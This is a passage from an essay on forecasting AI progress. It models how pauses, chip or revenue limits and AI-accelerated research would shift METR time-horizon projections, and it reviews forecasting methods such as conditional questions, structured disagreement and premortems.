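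Other measures show a larger gap. On the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September 2026, while Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its leading open model. The gap in time can still be short. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged the best closed ones by about three months on average. A company with a three-month lead has to recover much of a model's cost before customers can get something similar for much less.

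Some evidence suggests that customers will keep paying. According to Dataconomy, an Anthropic study found that businesses were not very sensitive to price and cared more about what a model could do. This helps the company only while its models are clearly better. If competition forces prices down, customers who are insensitive to price won't buy much more, and revenue will fall.

Rising costs are another part of the case for a slowdown. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. Rising costs and falling prices would reduce AI companies' profit margins. But outside investors pay for much of these companies' spending, so research might not slow until those investors lost confidence. American shale companies similarly grew for years on borrowed money. Revenue has kept growing so far, which makes this the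 least supported of the four mechanisms.

### A sensitivity test with two targets

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so it could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months, which is close to several recent estimates. The number of doublings needed to reach a target of $H$ hours is

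$$n = \log_2\left(\frac{H}{12}\right).$$

A working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, and ten working years, or 20,000 hours, takes 10.7. If every doubling takes $T$ months, the total is $nT$. If each doubling takes a fixed fraction $r$ of the time of the one before, the total is

$$T\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}.$$

The table changes one assumption at a time. Shrinking doubling times represent AI that speeds up research. A constant doubling time of seven months, about the average from 2019 to 2025, could result from scarce chips or weak revenue. The pause is a complete stop, much more severe than anything companies did in 2026.

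| Assumption | Months to 167 hours | Change | Months to 20,000 hours | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | 15 | – | 43 | – |
| Doubles every 7 months | 27 | +11 | 75 | +32 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 13 | −2 | 27 | −16 |
| One-year pause | 27 | +12 | 55 | +12 |

For projects that take a working month, the pause and the slower doublings matter about equally, and faster research hardly matters. For projects that take ten working years, slower doublings matter most and the pause matters least. This is because a pause adds the same 12 months to any target beyond it, while a change in the doubling time adds or removes months at every doubling. Politics is therefore important in forecasting whether AI will do month-long projects by 2028, while chips, money and the research loop matter more for decade-long projects.

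The mechanisms rank differently again when the question is how far AI will get by a certain date. After two years, the baseline reaches 768 hours. Doubling every seven months gives about 130 hours, a one-year pause gives 96, and doubling times that shrink as research speeds up give about 5,000. Faster research therefore raises the two-year forecast more than sixfold, although it made AI reach a working month only two months sooner.

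The sizes of the changes affect the ranking too. If each doubling took 20% less time than the last, instead of 10%, AI would reach 20,000 hours in 18 months. But doubling times can't keep shrinking for long, so the formula is more useful for a few doublings than for ten. With a 10% reduction, it gives a horizon of about 45 million hours after 36 months and an infinite one at 40 months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that infinite growth in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that progress can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

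The starting point matters less. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was six hours rather than 12, every date under the baseline comes four months later. Measuring future progress is a bigger problem. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure. Under the baseline, the horizon passes 16 hours within two months of the starting point. Both targets in the table are far beyond what METR can test, so its current measurements can't show which row is closest to the truth.

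### Finding the decisive assumption beforehand

Forecasters have several methods for finding assumptions that a sensitivity test leaves out, but hardly any evidence that these methods identify the right one.

Conditional questions ask how a forecast would change if something else happened first. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will complete ten-year projects by 2030. She thinks there is a 30% chance that independent reviewers will find a threefold acceleration at a leading company by the end of 2027. If they do, she would raise her forecast to 75%, and if they don't, she would lower it to 25%. Her expected change is

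$$0.3 \times 35 + 0.7 \times 15 = 21 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If another question would move her forecast by only 5 points either way, the reviewers' finding is much more informative. She has identified an important assumption and can now watch for evidence about it.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested a version of this in *Conditional Trees* (2024). Its researchers interviewed 24 AI experts and superforecasters and drew up 75 questions about events that would change the interviewees' minds about the risk from AI. Other superforecasters then estimated how much they would learn from each answer about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. This measures how much forecasters expect to learn, not whether the answers make their forecasts more accurate.

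Structured disagreement brings together people with opposing views and asks them to find the question that divides them. The institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) did this with 22 participants. One group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much after long discussions. They expected one of the best questions they found to close only about 5% of the gap by 2030. The method showed that no single near-term event explained the disagreement, but it did not find a decisive assumption.

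METR's November report worked better as a dividing question, although nobody designed it as one. The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed AI forecasts, and the researcher Paul Christiano both revised their timelines afterwards, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. If forecasters had written down in August what they would conclude from a result of 1.9, we could now tell which of them had treated the research loop as decisive all along. Without that record, a forecaster can claim that the result fitted what she already believed.

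In a premortem, forecasters imagine that the date has passed and their forecast was badly wrong, and each writes down why before hearing the others. This is well suited to finding mechanisms that a model leaves out, because it doesn't start from the model. If the officials who forecast supersonic airliner sales in 1967 had imagined that only 14 aircraft were sold and explained why, they might have thought of expensive fuel or cheap seats on larger aircraft, as well as the sonic boom.

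*Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as merely possible. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) found that a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan more than listing its strengths and weaknesses did. Neither of these premortem experiments checked whether people had named the cause that later mattered. A longer list of reasons may contain the right one, but it also contains more false alarms.

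In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend conditional questions, structured disagreement and published sensitivity tests for AI forecasts. They also acknowledge that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge its methods. The report reviews existing methods rather than testing new ones, and language models drafted most of its text under the direction of researchers at RAND, a policy institute.

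Its most practical suggestion is that forecasters decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider. One example is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's 26% measures something slightly different, but it was below 1% six months earlier, so a forecaster who assumes slow progress could soon have to reconsider. She would need to decide now who will measure the share and how, because the companies that hold the data also choose what to publish.
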